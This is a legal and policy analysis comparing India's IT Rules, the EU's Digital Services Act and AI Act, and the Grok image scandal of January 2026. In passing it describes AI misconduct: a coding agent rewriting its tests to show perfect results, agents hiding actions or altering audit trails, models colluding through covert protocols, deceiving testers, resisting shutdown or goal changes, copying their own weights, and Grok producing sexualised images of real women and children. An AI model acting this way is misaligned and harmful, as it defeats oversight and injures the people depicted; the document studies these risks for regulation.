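A committee that the ministry set up in July 2025 reached a similar view. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it, and several members were government officials. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the committee wrote that the immunity did not appear to cover many AI systems that produce or alter material themselves. It noted that the definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include cyber cafes, and recommended amending the Act to specify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. It favoured graded liability, based on what a company does, the risk it could foresee and the care it took.

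The government nevertheless still treated the IT Rules as its main means of enforcement. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary published in February, called them the "enforcement backbone for AI-related harms". In July a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether the government would distinguish systems that lead users to other people's content from systems that generate their own. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the junior minister Jitin Prasada replied that it depends on the service and its functions. That answer is legally defensible, but it means developers must wait for a dispute to find out which rules apply.

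Convenience explains much of this. The committee's recommendation requires an Act of Parliament, so even officials who fully accepted its reasoning would have found the Rules quicker to use.

### Loss of control in the 2025 guidelines

Platform disputes do not seem to have made Indian officials think of AI only as a source of bad content, since their general policy also addresses loss of control. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list it among six categories of risk, alongside malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. (The committee used "systemic risks" to mean such things as market concentration, a third meaning besides the two in EU law.) The committee also warned that advanced systems might create covert protocols for communicating with one another, or collaborate in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control".

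The committee's main remedy is human oversight. One of its seven principles is that people should have final control over AI systems as far as possible, and it recommended letting a person review or override a system's output at critical decision points. The committee recognised that this sometimes fails. In high-speed trading, for example, a system can make thousands of decisions before anyone can review one, so the committee suggested automatic circuit breakers and fixed limits on the system's actions. It also wanted regular testing, monitoring and audit trails in critical sectors.

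These precautions are sensible against an agent that makes mistakes, but weaker against one that conceals what it is doing, because human reviewers can override only what they see, and an audit trail helps only if the agent cannot alter it. The coding agent that rewrote its tests, for example, would have shown its reviewer perfect test results.

The committee wanted the IndiaAI Safety Institute to test systems, research risks, draft standards and advise regulators. Enforcement would stay with bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India. The committee also proposed a national database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. This arrangement draws more on financial regulation than on platform law, and the committee adapted its seven principles from a Reserve Bank report on AI in finance.

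But the guidelines are advice. The committee said that India did not need a separate AI law at this stage and told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary", a much looser approach than the permission rule of March 2024. Prasada made the guidelines sound more binding than they are when he told Parliament that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", as Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* reported. A regulator could use its existing powers to stop a dangerous system in a bank or a power grid, but the guidelines give it no new ones.

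Officials had therefore identified loss of control by November 2025. The binding rules that they issued three months later were about deepfakes.

### The amendment of February 2026

The ministry notified the amendment on 10 February 2026, published answers to common questions about it, and brought it into force on 20 February. The timing was connected to a notice the ministry had sent X in January over sexual images made by the Grok chatbot, but the ministry had been working on deepfake rules since at least October 2025, when it published a draft.

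The amendment introduced the term "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* quotes the definition, which covers audio, visual or audiovisual material that someone has used a computer to create or alter artificially or algorithmically, so that it appears real. The material must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. The definition therefore covers a clone of a bank manager's voice but not an obvious cartoon of the manager.

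Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-generated content and combating deepfakes* (2026) sets out three exclusions. The first covers routine editing, such as brightening a photograph. The second covers documents, presentations and teaching materials made in good faith, as long as nobody uses the exclusion to produce a false record such as a forged certificate. The third covers tools that improve accessibility or clarity, for example by adding subtitles, without changing anything material.

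Services that let people make or share synthetic material must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating or sharing prohibited kinds. These include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, forged documents, deceptive impersonations and material that helps people obtain or make explosives or weapons. Services must put a prominent label on everything else that meets the definition and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make it. They may not offer a tool for removing the label or the metadata. In answers reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, the ministry gives an "export without metadata" button as an example.

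The duty to stop users from creating prohibited material goes further than a takedown rule, because a developer cannot meet it by deleting things afterwards. The developer has to train the model to refuse, or filter requests and pictures, so the rule affects how the model behaves. But the developer does not have to test how often the refusals fail or show anyone the results, and the ministry has not said what counts as a reasonable measure.

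Large social media services, which already had heavier duties, must now ask users whether an upload is synthetic before publishing it, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the upload if it is synthetic. A large platform that knowingly permits or promotes synthetic material in breach of the rules, or knowingly fails to act on it, has by definition failed in its due diligence and can lose its safe harbour. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the rules do not define "knowingly". It is therefore unclear whether a platform keeps its safe harbour when its detector misses a deepfake, so platforms have a reason to label too much, and users who see the label everywhere will learn to ignore it.

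Some commentary still misses changes between the October 2025 draft and the final rules. In particular, the final rules dropped the draft's requirement that a label cover 10% of an image.

| | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Any artificially made or altered information that seems authentic, including text | Realistic audio and visual material depicting people or events |
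| Exclusions | None for good-faith uses | Routine editing, honest documents, accessibility tools |
| Services with general duties | Those that let users make synthetic material | Those that let users make or share it |
| Label | At least 10% of the image, or the first 10% of the audio | Prominent, with no fixed size |
| Declarations by users of large platforms | Required | Required |
| Removal after an official order | 36 hours, as before | Three hours |

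Most of these changes favour the companies, and critics of the draft got part of what they wanted. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, had asked the ministry to exempt harmless uses and to define synthetic material by the intent to deceive. It got the exemptions but not the test of intent. WITNESS also argued that the framework was "too broad and platform-centric" and that India should write a separate, risk-based transparency law. The ministry kept the platform framework and extended it to services that merely carry synthetic material, which could include cloud storage.

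The rules show some signs of hasty drafting. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published six days after they took effect, fixed two passages that cited India's code of criminal procedure but not the penal code that defines the offences.

### Whether the rules cover text

Lawyers differ on whether the definition covers AI-generated text. Freshfields says it does not, and so does Khaitan & Co in *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, published on Mondaq. JSA is more cautious in *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), suggesting that text "may not" be covered unless it creates a false document.

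The first view, that the definition excludes purely written content, is right. The definition names only audio and visual material, and Nishith Desai Associates reports that the ministry confirmed the exclusion of purely written content in its published answers. JSA doubts this because the rules mention false documents, but those mentions appear in an exclusion and in the list of prohibited material. An exclusion can only narrow a definition, and the prohibition applies only to material that already meets the definition. A picture of a forged degree certificate can be covered because it is a picture. The ministry's answers are not legally binding, so a court could disagree, but it would have to interpret "audio, visual or audio-visual" as including an essay.

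This gives some odd results. A realistic AI-made video showing how to build a bomb falls under the new duty of prevention, but the same instructions in writing do not. A chatbot's text recommending a poisonous dose of painkiller needs no label, though a convincing video of a doctor giving the same advice might. The amendment also would not have applied to Gemini's answer about Modi, which had led the ministry to write to AI companies. The March 2024 advisory had mentioned synthetic text, so the binding rules are narrower than the advisory on this point.

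Other parts of the IT Rules still cover text. Rule 3(1)(b) applies to unlawful writing that users post, as Freshfields notes, and so does the new three-hour deadline. If a user copies a chatbot's libel onto a social network, an official can order the network to remove it by that deadline. Whether the company behind the chatbot has any duty under the Rules for producing the libel depends on the question that Prasada did not answer.

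### Three hours, and the Sahyog ruling

The three-hour deadline for removing content starts when a service receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. Services must act within two hours on a person's complaint about nude, sexual or morphed images of themselves. The ministry also cut the time for general complaints from 15 days to seven.

Many of the official notices arrive through Sahyog, a portal the Home Ministry launched in 2024 for central and state agencies to send takedown notices to platforms. X challenged it in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act only describes when an intermediary loses its immunity and gives nobody the power to order a removal. The government could already block content under Section 69A, which is limited to grounds such as national security and public order and requires written reasons and review by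 a committee. The Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in 2015 partly because of those safeguards, and X argued that Sahyog let thousands of officials avoid them.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the challenge in September 2025. He called the portal "an instrument of public good" and held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the right to free speech because the Indian constitution gives it only to citizens. He also held that the 2015 judgment concerned an earlier set of rules and did not control the 2021 ones. X said it would appeal.

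X's argument about the statute seems stronger than the outcome suggests. Ignoring a notice under Section 79(3)(b) is not in itself an offence, and a court must still decide whether the material was unlawful. These limits make little difference in practice, because few companies will risk criminal liability to defend a stranger's post. The holding on free speech weakens them further, because the platform cannot invoke the constitutional right and citizens who can may not know that it received a notice.

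A month after the ruling, the government made some concessions by amending the procedure for these notices. The amendments allowed only senior officials to send them, required reasons and introduced a monthly review. Digital India, the government's digital programme, presented the changes as safeguards for transparent and proportionate removal. The officials who can send notices still hold varied posts. In May, for example, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its joint secretary for films to send them.

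Free-speech groups objected more strongly to the three-hour limit, which was not in the draft the ministry put out for comment. On the day it took effect, Bordoloi (2026) asked in *The 3-Hour Countdown* whether it was a masterstroke for online safety or "the death knell for digital freedom". The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, warned that such deadlines leave no time for meaningful human review. Lawyers who advise the companies expect similar problems. For example, Nishith Desai Associates wrote that platforms may remove too much material if they have too little time to assess a request.

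In its published answers, the ministry defends the amendment by pointing to fraud by impersonation, sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and fabricated footage of riots. A two-hour limit is easy to justify for intimate images made without consent, because speed matters so much and a reviewer can usually recognise the problem at a glance. It is much harder to decide in three hours whether a political video is unlawful or satirical. The danger of deepfakes only partly justifies the three-hour deadline, because the ministry applied it to every kind of unlawful material, including ordinary posts made without AI.

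Deadlines for removing material also do little about the model that made it. After a platform deletes a fake video, another user can ask the model for a new one. Only the duty to prevent creation addresses this, and that duty has no deadline and no test for compliance.

In December 2026 the ministry responded to one of the complaints. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported an advisory asking platforms to share government notices, including the alleged violation, with affected users. Users could then challenge a removal in court. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A.

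### From advice to binding orders

That request is only an advisory, as the permission rule of 2024 was. The ministry wants to make such advisories binding. In March 2026 it published draft amendments, which MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) describes as clarificatory and procedural changes to "strengthen enforceability of Ministry directions". In August an official said the ministry might adopt one part separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). That part would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's advisories, clarifications, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action.

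If such a rule had been in force on 1 March 2024, an intermediary that offered an under-tested model without permission could have lost its safe harbour because of a letter that the ministry withdrew two weeks later. The ministry could use the power for alignment, by directing companies to test agents for disobedience before release, but it could also direct them to change how a model answers questions about the prime minister. Parliament would not have to debate either instruction first. A company could challenge the rule by arguing that Section 79 lets the government prescribe guidelines but does not let it treat every letter as a guideline.

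Officials are meanwhile questioning whether large platforms deserve immunity at all. *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that in September the government questioned whether Meta is an intermediary for the ads on Facebook and Instagram. *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that officials said in November they were considering ending blanket protection for any social media service that uses algorithms to rank or promote posts. One official said that such a service is "no longer just a pipeline". Only messaging services that do not interfere with content would keep full protection. The discussions are at an early stage, and the change would require amending the IT Act.

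A company that loses immunity for ranking other people's posts could hardly expect to keep it for posts its own model writes. The proposal would therefore settle much of the question of whether chatbots qualify for immunity, although the officials were talking about social media. Since the Gemini episode, the ministry has put pressure on AI companies by threatening to remove their safe harbour, and that threat would not work on a company that had already lost it.

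## Risk-assessment duties: the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess and reduce systemic risks, on penalty of a fine. This duty applies whether or not a safe harbour protects the service, so the EU can put pressure even on a company that has no immunity to lose. A company whose own model writes all its content can have the same duties as one that hosts other people's posts. The AI Act, passed in 2024, also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the risks it covers are partly different.

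### Articles 34, 35, 37 and 40

Suppose a chatbot gives a parent a poisonous dose of painkiller for a small child, and the Commission has designated that chatbot under the Digital Services Act. Article 34 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the chatbot's owner to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service. A tendency to get children's doses wrong would count as a systemic risk, though one bad answer would not. In a service with millions of users, that tendency is a foreseeable danger to public health and to minors, both of which Article 34 names.

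The owner must consider how likely and severe the harm is, and how its algorithms, moderation, terms of use, advertising and data handling affect that harm. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service and differences between regions and languages, so testing the chatbot only in English would not be enough if it makes more mistakes in Hungarian. The owner must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

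Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads the risks listed in Article 34 as a minimum that companies can add to, so a company could in principle report that its agents disobey instructions. But Article 34 does not require it to check for this, and few companies will report a risk that the regulator has not named.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, and suggests eleven kinds. Several, such as handling complaints faster or working with trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority), assume that users post things. Others suit a chatbot. Its owner could test and adapt its algorithms by retraining the model on questions about medicine, or change the design so that parents see a pharmacist's advice line. The owner must also consider the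 effect on fundamental rights, so it would struggle to justify blocking every question about children's health. Palumbo points out that the company chooses which risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision, and that the Act does not clearly require it to address every risk it finds.

Article 37 sets the terms of the yearly audit. The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see data, visit premises and question staff, and must give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The auditor checks whether the company met its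 legal duties. For the painkiller problem, those duties are to look for dosage errors diligently and take reasonable steps, so a company could pass while its chatbot still made some errors.

Article 40 lets the Commission and the national regulator demand any data they need to check compliance, and make the company explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Researchers can apply to the national regulator for vetting under Article 40(4). If they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and meet the other conditions, they can get unpublished data to study systemic risks or the company's measures against them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using this route to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries are taking readers away from news sites.

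Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to data that is already public on the service. This access is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because chatbot conversations are private and two parents who ask the same question may get different answers. Researchers can send the chatbot their own questions, but they would probably need vetted access to learn what real parents ask and are told. Vetted access has started slowly in at least one country. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six of them.

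### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

These duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, and it designated its first chatbot on 31 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (IP/26/1772) announced ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine, a category that had previously included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. Jim Jordan had called ChatGPT a very large online *platform* ten months earlier, but that category is for services that spread users' material to the public.

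Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and returns results in any format in which they can find related information. A chatbot with web access takes queries on any subject and can search anywhere on the public web. It answers with a paragraph instead of a list of links, but the definition allows "any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) argued that the Commission should classify a service by what it does for its users, and that a service which synthesises answers can still be a search engine.

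The best objection is that ChatGPT is not an intermediary, because it writes its own sentences and the user may never visit the websites behind them. This is reasonable, but EU legislators had largely answered it before the Commission had to. Recital 119, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, states that AI systems may be used to provide an online search engine, and gives the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single output. A recital is not binding, but it is good evidence of what the legislators thought their terms could cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued for designation in 2023, add that OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the Digital Services Act's general duties for search engines since 2024.

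The number of users was much easier to settle. OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, against a threshold of 45 million. PPC Land notes that the Commission published this figure without endorsing OpenAI's counting method. However, the true number would fall below the threshold only if OpenAI had overstated it more than threefold. OpenAI had already reported 120.4 million users the previous October, which was also well above the threshold.

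As in India, a company can have these duties without getting much protection from liability. Designation under the Digital Services Act does not extend the Act's liability exemptions to text that ChatGPT writes, so OpenAI may still be liable under national law if an answer is libellous.

Publications disagreed about when the new duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave OpenAI until the end of November, and PPC Land gave it until the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", which agrees with Article 33(6) of the Act. Four months from 31 August is the end of December, so MLex's date is a month too early. OpenAI's first risk assessment is due when the duties start to apply, so nobody can judge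 it yet.

### Chat that does not search

Most people use ChatGPT mainly for things other than search, such as correcting an essay or talking about a bad day, and it often answers without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate the service's functions. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI must assess the risks of conversations that involve no web search.

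Earlier designations suggest it might not have to. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages, and in January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public. OpenAI could argue that private chat is its equivalent of private messaging.

The comparison is weak, though, because people write WhatsApp messages, while the same OpenAI model may write answers both with and without drawing on websites. If the model encourages a teenager's despair, the danger is the same whether or not it looked something up first. Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. The Commission could agree, since it claimed in its release the power to examine the functions behind a designated service and, "where applicable, any related system". Treating the chat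 function as a related system seems the better reading, but a court may have to decide.

Advertising could test the same boundary. OpenAI began showing ads to some European users in August 2026. It will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable archive of the ads. If a model learned to steer people towards a sponsor's product while appearing to give neutral advice, it would be serving its developer at the user's expense. That is close to an alignment problem, and regulators could investigate it under the Digital Services Act.

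### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Digital Services Act does not define systemic risk, but Article 3(65) of the AI Act does. Its definition covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", as a fault in one model would if a thousand companies had built products on it.

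Article 51 sets out which models count. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and falls just short. With 200 billion weights it needs about 1.8 × 10^25 and is over the line. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

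The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the model's size, benchmark scores, and number of users.

Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
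- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of the risks. Some, such as disinformation and harmful bias, would also fit in the Digital Services Act. Others involve models that copy themselves, help with biological weapons or interfere with critical infrastructure. The recital also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is roughly what alignment researchers mean by misalignment. Section 230, India's IT Rules and the Digital Services Act contain nothing similar.

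### How much the EU borrowed

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no risk-assessment duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The EU had adopted the Digital Services Act a few weeks before that release, so legislators had a recent example of how to supervise a few very large technology companies.

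Palumbo argues that the two laws share one regulatory approach. Both make a private company assess large-scale dangers to society and choose its own remedies, and both put the Commission in charge. He finds that "systemic risk" may mean nearly the same thing in both laws in practice. For example, the AI Act's seemingly closed list of protected interests includes "society as a whole", which is so vague that almost anything could fit. The AI Act also refers to effects on the EU market, but Palumbo doubts that this narrows the definition much, because both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate that market.

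EU legislators used the term "systemic risk" before either law, in 2010, when they set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for dangers to the financial system. A bank's failure is systemic if it brings down other banks, and a regulator can at least try to trace who owes money to whom. According to Palumbo, nobody has a comparable theory of how a feed or a chatbot damages a social system such as civic discourse. Companies must therefore measure risks to things that the laws do not define and that politicians disagree about.

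Many businesses may depend on one AI model, so a hidden fault in it can appear in all their products at once. In this respect, the risks covered by the AI Act are more like those in banking than the risks covered by the Digital Services Act, which come mostly from the size of a platform's own audience.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a company under the duties | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | More than 10^25 training operations, other evidence of high-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision |
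| Source of the risk | Design, functioning or use of the service | Development, release or use of the model |
| Main method | A yearly assessment, and another before critical new features | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |
| Outside scrutiny | A yearly audit; access to data for researchers | The Commission can evaluate the model; no right of access for researchers |
| Serious incidents | No general duty to report them | The developer reports them to the AI Office |
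| Maximum fine | 6% of global turnover | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Palumbo argues persuasively that the two laws protect similar interests, but the differences in the table matter more for alignment. He recognises the most important one, which is that a model can create systemic risk under the AI Act even if it has few users. The AI Act also requires a company to test what its model can be made to do, whereas a platform could base much of its assessment on what has already happened to its users.

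The parts of the AI Act that depart from the DSA have a different origin. In October 2023, two months before EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act, President Biden's executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and treated them as a matter of national security. The Act's Recital 110 attributes its concern with misuse and loss of control to "international approaches", not to the EU's experience with platforms. So the EU seems to have borrowed central enforcement by the Commission, and the idea of making companies assess and mitigate systemic risk, from the DSA. It took the test for who is covered, and much of the list of dangers, from people who were worried about powerful AI models.

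### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain how to test a model for any of this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which came out in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk. As Palumbo notes, the Code names risks that the Act's definition does not list. Developers who sign must always assess four of them:

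- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

The last is closest to the old arguments about disinformation. Even there, the Code covers what a model can do to people's beliefs, and a developer could not comply by deleting false posts.

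The Code defines loss of control largely in the usual way. It lists misalignment with human intent, deception, evasion of oversight and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. The Code also treats a model's tendencies as a source of risk separate from its abilities, so an evaluator has to check whether a coding agent tends to rewrite its tests as well as measure its skill.

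A signatory first writes a framework setting out the levels of risk it will accept. It then evaluates each model against those levels, adds safeguards where the risk is too high, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. In many cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, a risk that social networks don't pose, the signatory must send a first report within five days of learning of it.

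The weakness is that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A company might accept a model that deceives testers in 2% of trials, and the Commission would have to show that this was unreasonable without a settled scientific standard to rely on. Platforms have the same freedom under Article 35 of the DSA, and legislators may have been wrong to copy it into the AI Act. But if they had fixed exact tests in 2024, those tests would have been designed for that year's models and might not have suited later ones.

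Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It must still comply with Article 55, but has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the risk of losing control of a model, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

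The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has also been able to demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

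Judging by the Digital Services Act, four months is too short to produce an enforcement record. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products, 19 months after it opened proceedings. A case under the AI Act that began on the first possible day and moved at the same speed would end in March 2028, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. The Temu fine does show that the Commission is willing to punish a poor risk assessment in itself, and companies that owe similar assessments under the AI Act will have noticed.

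### A little-used model and a popular chatbot

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. The developer of such a model might sell it only to forty drug companies in Europe, where about two thousand scientists would use it to plan experiments.

The Digital Services Act imposes none of its systemic-risk duties on this developer, because the model is not a search engine or a platform and its two thousand users are far below the threshold of 45 million. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission and carry out the duties in Article 55. If the developer has signed the Code, it must test whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen and whether the model deceives the scientists who supervise it. This is the right result, because a model can do great harm even if only one person uses it, or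 if it escapes control and nobody is using it.

A hypothetical chatbot searches the web, and 60 million Europeans use it every month. Its model has 30 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the AI Act's threshold. Once the Commission designates the chatbot under the Digital Services Act, its owner must assess and reduce the risk that it recommends poisonous doses for children, misleads voters or worsens users' mental health. Auditors check this work, and vetted researchers can request data.

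The AI Act requires much less of this second developer. Like most developers of general-purpose models, the developer must document the model and have a copyright policy, and the chatbot must make clear that it is a machine. The developer does not have to test the model for loss of control. The Commission could decide that the model's popularity gives it an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models, since the number of users is one of the criteria in Annex XIII. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer of a model with unremarkable capabilities would have a good argument against the decision.

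The outcome changes if the developer removes web search and sells the chatbot as a companion for lonely people. It would no longer fit Article 3(j), and it would not be a platform either unless users could publish something to the public. An app that 60 million people talk to every day would then fall outside both sets of systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission used Annex XIII. Other EU rules, such as data protection and consumer law, would still apply, but nobody would have to assess the app's effect on mental health across its user population, even though Article 34 describes that kind of harm.

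### When both laws apply

ChatGPT has enough users to meet the Digital Services Act's threshold, and OpenAI's most capable models are the kind for which the EU wrote Article 55 of the AI Act. The EU therefore had to decide how the two laws fit together. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, models and systems embedded in a designated platform or search engine are subject to the Digital Services Act's risk rules. The corresponding AI Act duties are presumed fulfilled unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover "emerge and are identified".

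The presumption covers only corresponding duties, and nothing in the Digital Services Act corresponds to testing whether a model resists being switched off. OpenAI could therefore use one assessment of election misinformation for both laws, but would still have to test for loss of control separately. A more generous reading could excuse OpenAI from much of Article 55, because a company that assesses only the risks in the Digital Services Act is unlikely to identify any others, but that reading is less faithful to the text.

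In July 2026 legislators revisited the overlap between the two acts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that also banned "nudification" tools, makes the AI Office the only supervisor under the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated service. A system here means the finished product, including its interface, instructions and filters, as distinct from the model inside it. For these systems, the amendment's preamble calls the risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the Digital Services Act "the first point of entry". The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may ask for its opinion.

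The EU has divided alignment between two laws. Questions about what a popular chatbot should say to a child or a voter fall mainly under the Digital Services Act, while the AI Act covers whether a capable model deceives its developers or escapes their control. This division is strong evidence that officials steeped in platform disputes can see AI as more than a source of bad content. EU legislators had just finished the Digital Services Act and were free to write something new. They reused its risk-assessment approach, which is consistent with regulators borrowing familiar instruments, but applied it to dangers that no platform had presented.

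Assessment of the most popular AI systems still begins under platform law. The AI Office also belongs to the Commission department that enforces the Digital Services Act, which reinforces platform law's influence. The two groups of officials could benefit from sharing what they learn, but the July amendment limits this. According to its preamble, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an audit of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act found signs that the model behaved better when it recognised a test, the AI Office would need OpenAI's consent to use that finding in its own case. Without consent, it would have to obtain the evidence again using its own powers.

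## One model, several laws: the Grok image scandal of January 2026

In the last days of 2025, X gave its users a new way to edit photographs. Someone who saw a picture of a real woman could ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Many governments had to respond to the same behaviour by the same model within a few weeks, each under its own laws. Their responses are the closest thing available to a natural experiment on how platform law affects the treatment of AI, though the comparison is imperfect because officials watched their counterparts abroad and X's changes to Grok affected several of their cases at once.

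### What Grok did, and how often

The editing feature appeared on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Requests rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They analysed 525,000 of these images with two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

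The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that Musk had sued over earlier research, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It classed about 65% as sexualised, which implies some three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

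These totals need some care because the group counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised and did not examine the original photographs or establish who had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum and a broad research category as a legal one. A smaller sample provides better evidence on consent. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin had collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors.

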